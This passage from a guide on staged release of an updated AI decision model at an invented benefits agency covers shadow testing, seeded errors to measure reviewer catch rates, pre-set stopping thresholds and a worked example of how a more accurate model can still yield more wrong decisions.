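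5. **Expand or roll back.** If the results are good, the new version moves to half of the cases and then to all of them. If they are bad, staff restore the old version and recheck the decisions that the new one influenced.

Step 3 uses staff time efficiently because cases where both versions give the same answer don't help determine which is more accurate. Suppose the new version is 96% accurate and introduces errors in 2% of the cases that the old one got right. Among 5,000 cases in two weeks, it would fix about 145 errors and introduce about 95. Checking these 240 cases would take about 80 hours. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand tests. Staff should also check a small sample of cases where the versions agree, since both can make the same mistake.

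In step 4, a tenth of the invented agency's caseload is only 1,000 cases a month. Planting 170 errors among them would make errors so common that reviewers would probably become more careful than usual. Planting 40 would be more realistic, but would reliably reveal only a large fall in the catch rate, such as from 60% to 30%. The agency can look for a smaller fall when it expands the changed system to half of its cases, because it can then plant 170 errors among the 5,000 monthly cases on each version.

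During the half-and-half stage, the agency can randomly assign three of its six reviewers to each version, since switching between versions all day would be confusing. It can then compare each reviewer's catch rate with that reviewer's earlier rate. With only three people per version, the comparison will still be rough.

The first three steps don't affect any decisions, so staff can complete them during a freeze if they have already installed the software they need. The last two have to wait until the freeze ends. If the invented agency starts using its new model on a tenth of cases on February 23, after releasing the repairs, and spends a month at each stage, the test will end in late April. But its supplier has promised to keep the old version only until February 28. The agency would have to get the supplier to extend that date before starting the test, or it might be unable to roll back.

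### Stopping thresholds

The agency should write down what would stop the release before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people who have spent months on a new model will be tempted to explain away a bad one. These thresholds are examples for the invented agency:

| Stage | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Fixed cases | The new version gets any of 50 essential cases wrong, such as a clear exemption from a work requirement |
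| Changed cases | It introduces more errors than it fixes, either overall or among denials |
| A tenth of cases | Reviewers catch fewer than 16 of 40 seeded errors |
| Half of cases | The formula gives more wrong decisions per 10,000 cases than with the old version, or the catch rate for wrongful denials is below 50% |
| Any live stage | One fault causes five wrongful denials in a week, or a test case reaches an applicant |

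The threshold of 16 would stop a release almost 90% of the time if the true catch rate had fallen to 30%, and would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time if the rate were still 60%. But it would stop only about one in five releases with a catch rate of 45%, so passing this stage isn't enough reason to give the new version every case.

Staff should compare the results with the first four thresholds on dates they choose in advance. If they checked the catch rate every day and stopped at the first bad figure, they would eventually reject a good version by chance. They should still check for serious harm every day.

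The head of quality control should propose the thresholds, and the operations director should approve them. Neither the supplier nor the team that built the change should have a vote. The duty manager can then stop the release as soon as it crosses a threshold, without asking whether the case counts. The agency could also ask benefit recipients to comment on the thresholds for denials, because those figures reflect how much harm it is willing to risk. The agency should name someone responsible for making sure the tests happen. Over two years, about half of the airports with body scanners reported no results from required checkpoint drills on the scanners, and GAO found that TSA wasn't sure which of its offices should enforce the requirement.

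### How a more accurate model can fail

Suppose the old version is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and the new one in 400. Of those 400, 210 are pay mistakes, which reviewers know well and catch 60% of the time. The other 190 are a new kind of mistake in housing costs, and reviewers catch only 20% of these because the old version rarely got housing costs wrong. The false override rate stays the same, at just over 1%.

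| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI proposals | 500 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 300 | 164 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 200 | 236 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers spoil | 100 | 101 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 337 |

The agency makes more mistakes with the new model, even though the model itself makes a fifth fewer, because the agency's overall catch rate has fallen from 60% to 41%. The catch rate would have to be about 50% for the agency to make as few mistakes as it did with the old model. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in their game.

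The agency would miss this problem if it reused its old planted errors. Reviewers would still catch 60% of the planted pay mistakes, and the formula would predict only 261 wrong decisions. The errors planted in step 4 therefore have to come from the new version's mistakes.

A difference of 37 wrong decisions could be due to chance, so the result doesn't prove that the new version is worse. But the agency doesn't need proof to keep a version that already works. It can show reviewers examples of the housing mistakes, highlight the rent figure on the lease, and repeat the limited release. If the catch rate for housing mistakes rose to 50%, the new version would leave about 280 wrong decisions and meet that threshold.

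### A shorter test for urgent exceptions

The full test takes more than two months, which is too long for a fault that is already costing people money and makes little sense for a small repair. The test for an exception should cover whatever the change could plausibly break, and the approver should weigh the risk of skipping a step against the harm from each day of delay.

To test the fix for the weekly-pay mistake, for example, staff could rerun the fixed set of 500 cases along with 50 pay stubs in the affected layout, some weekly and some two-weekly. They could then run the fix in the background for a day and inspect every case in which the income figure changed. If the fix passes, they would release it and, for the first week, have reviewers check the tool's figure against the pay dates in every file with that layout. The following month, the agency would plant errors and measure the catch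 rate again.

A change in the law needs a different comparison, because the old version's answers will no longer be correct. For the January work requirements, policy staff should work out the correct results by hand for a set of made-up applicants, including some with missing information, and compare the new version's results with their own. The written approval should list each step that staff postponed and give a deadline for finishing it. If they miss a deadline, the approver should decide again whether the change can stay.
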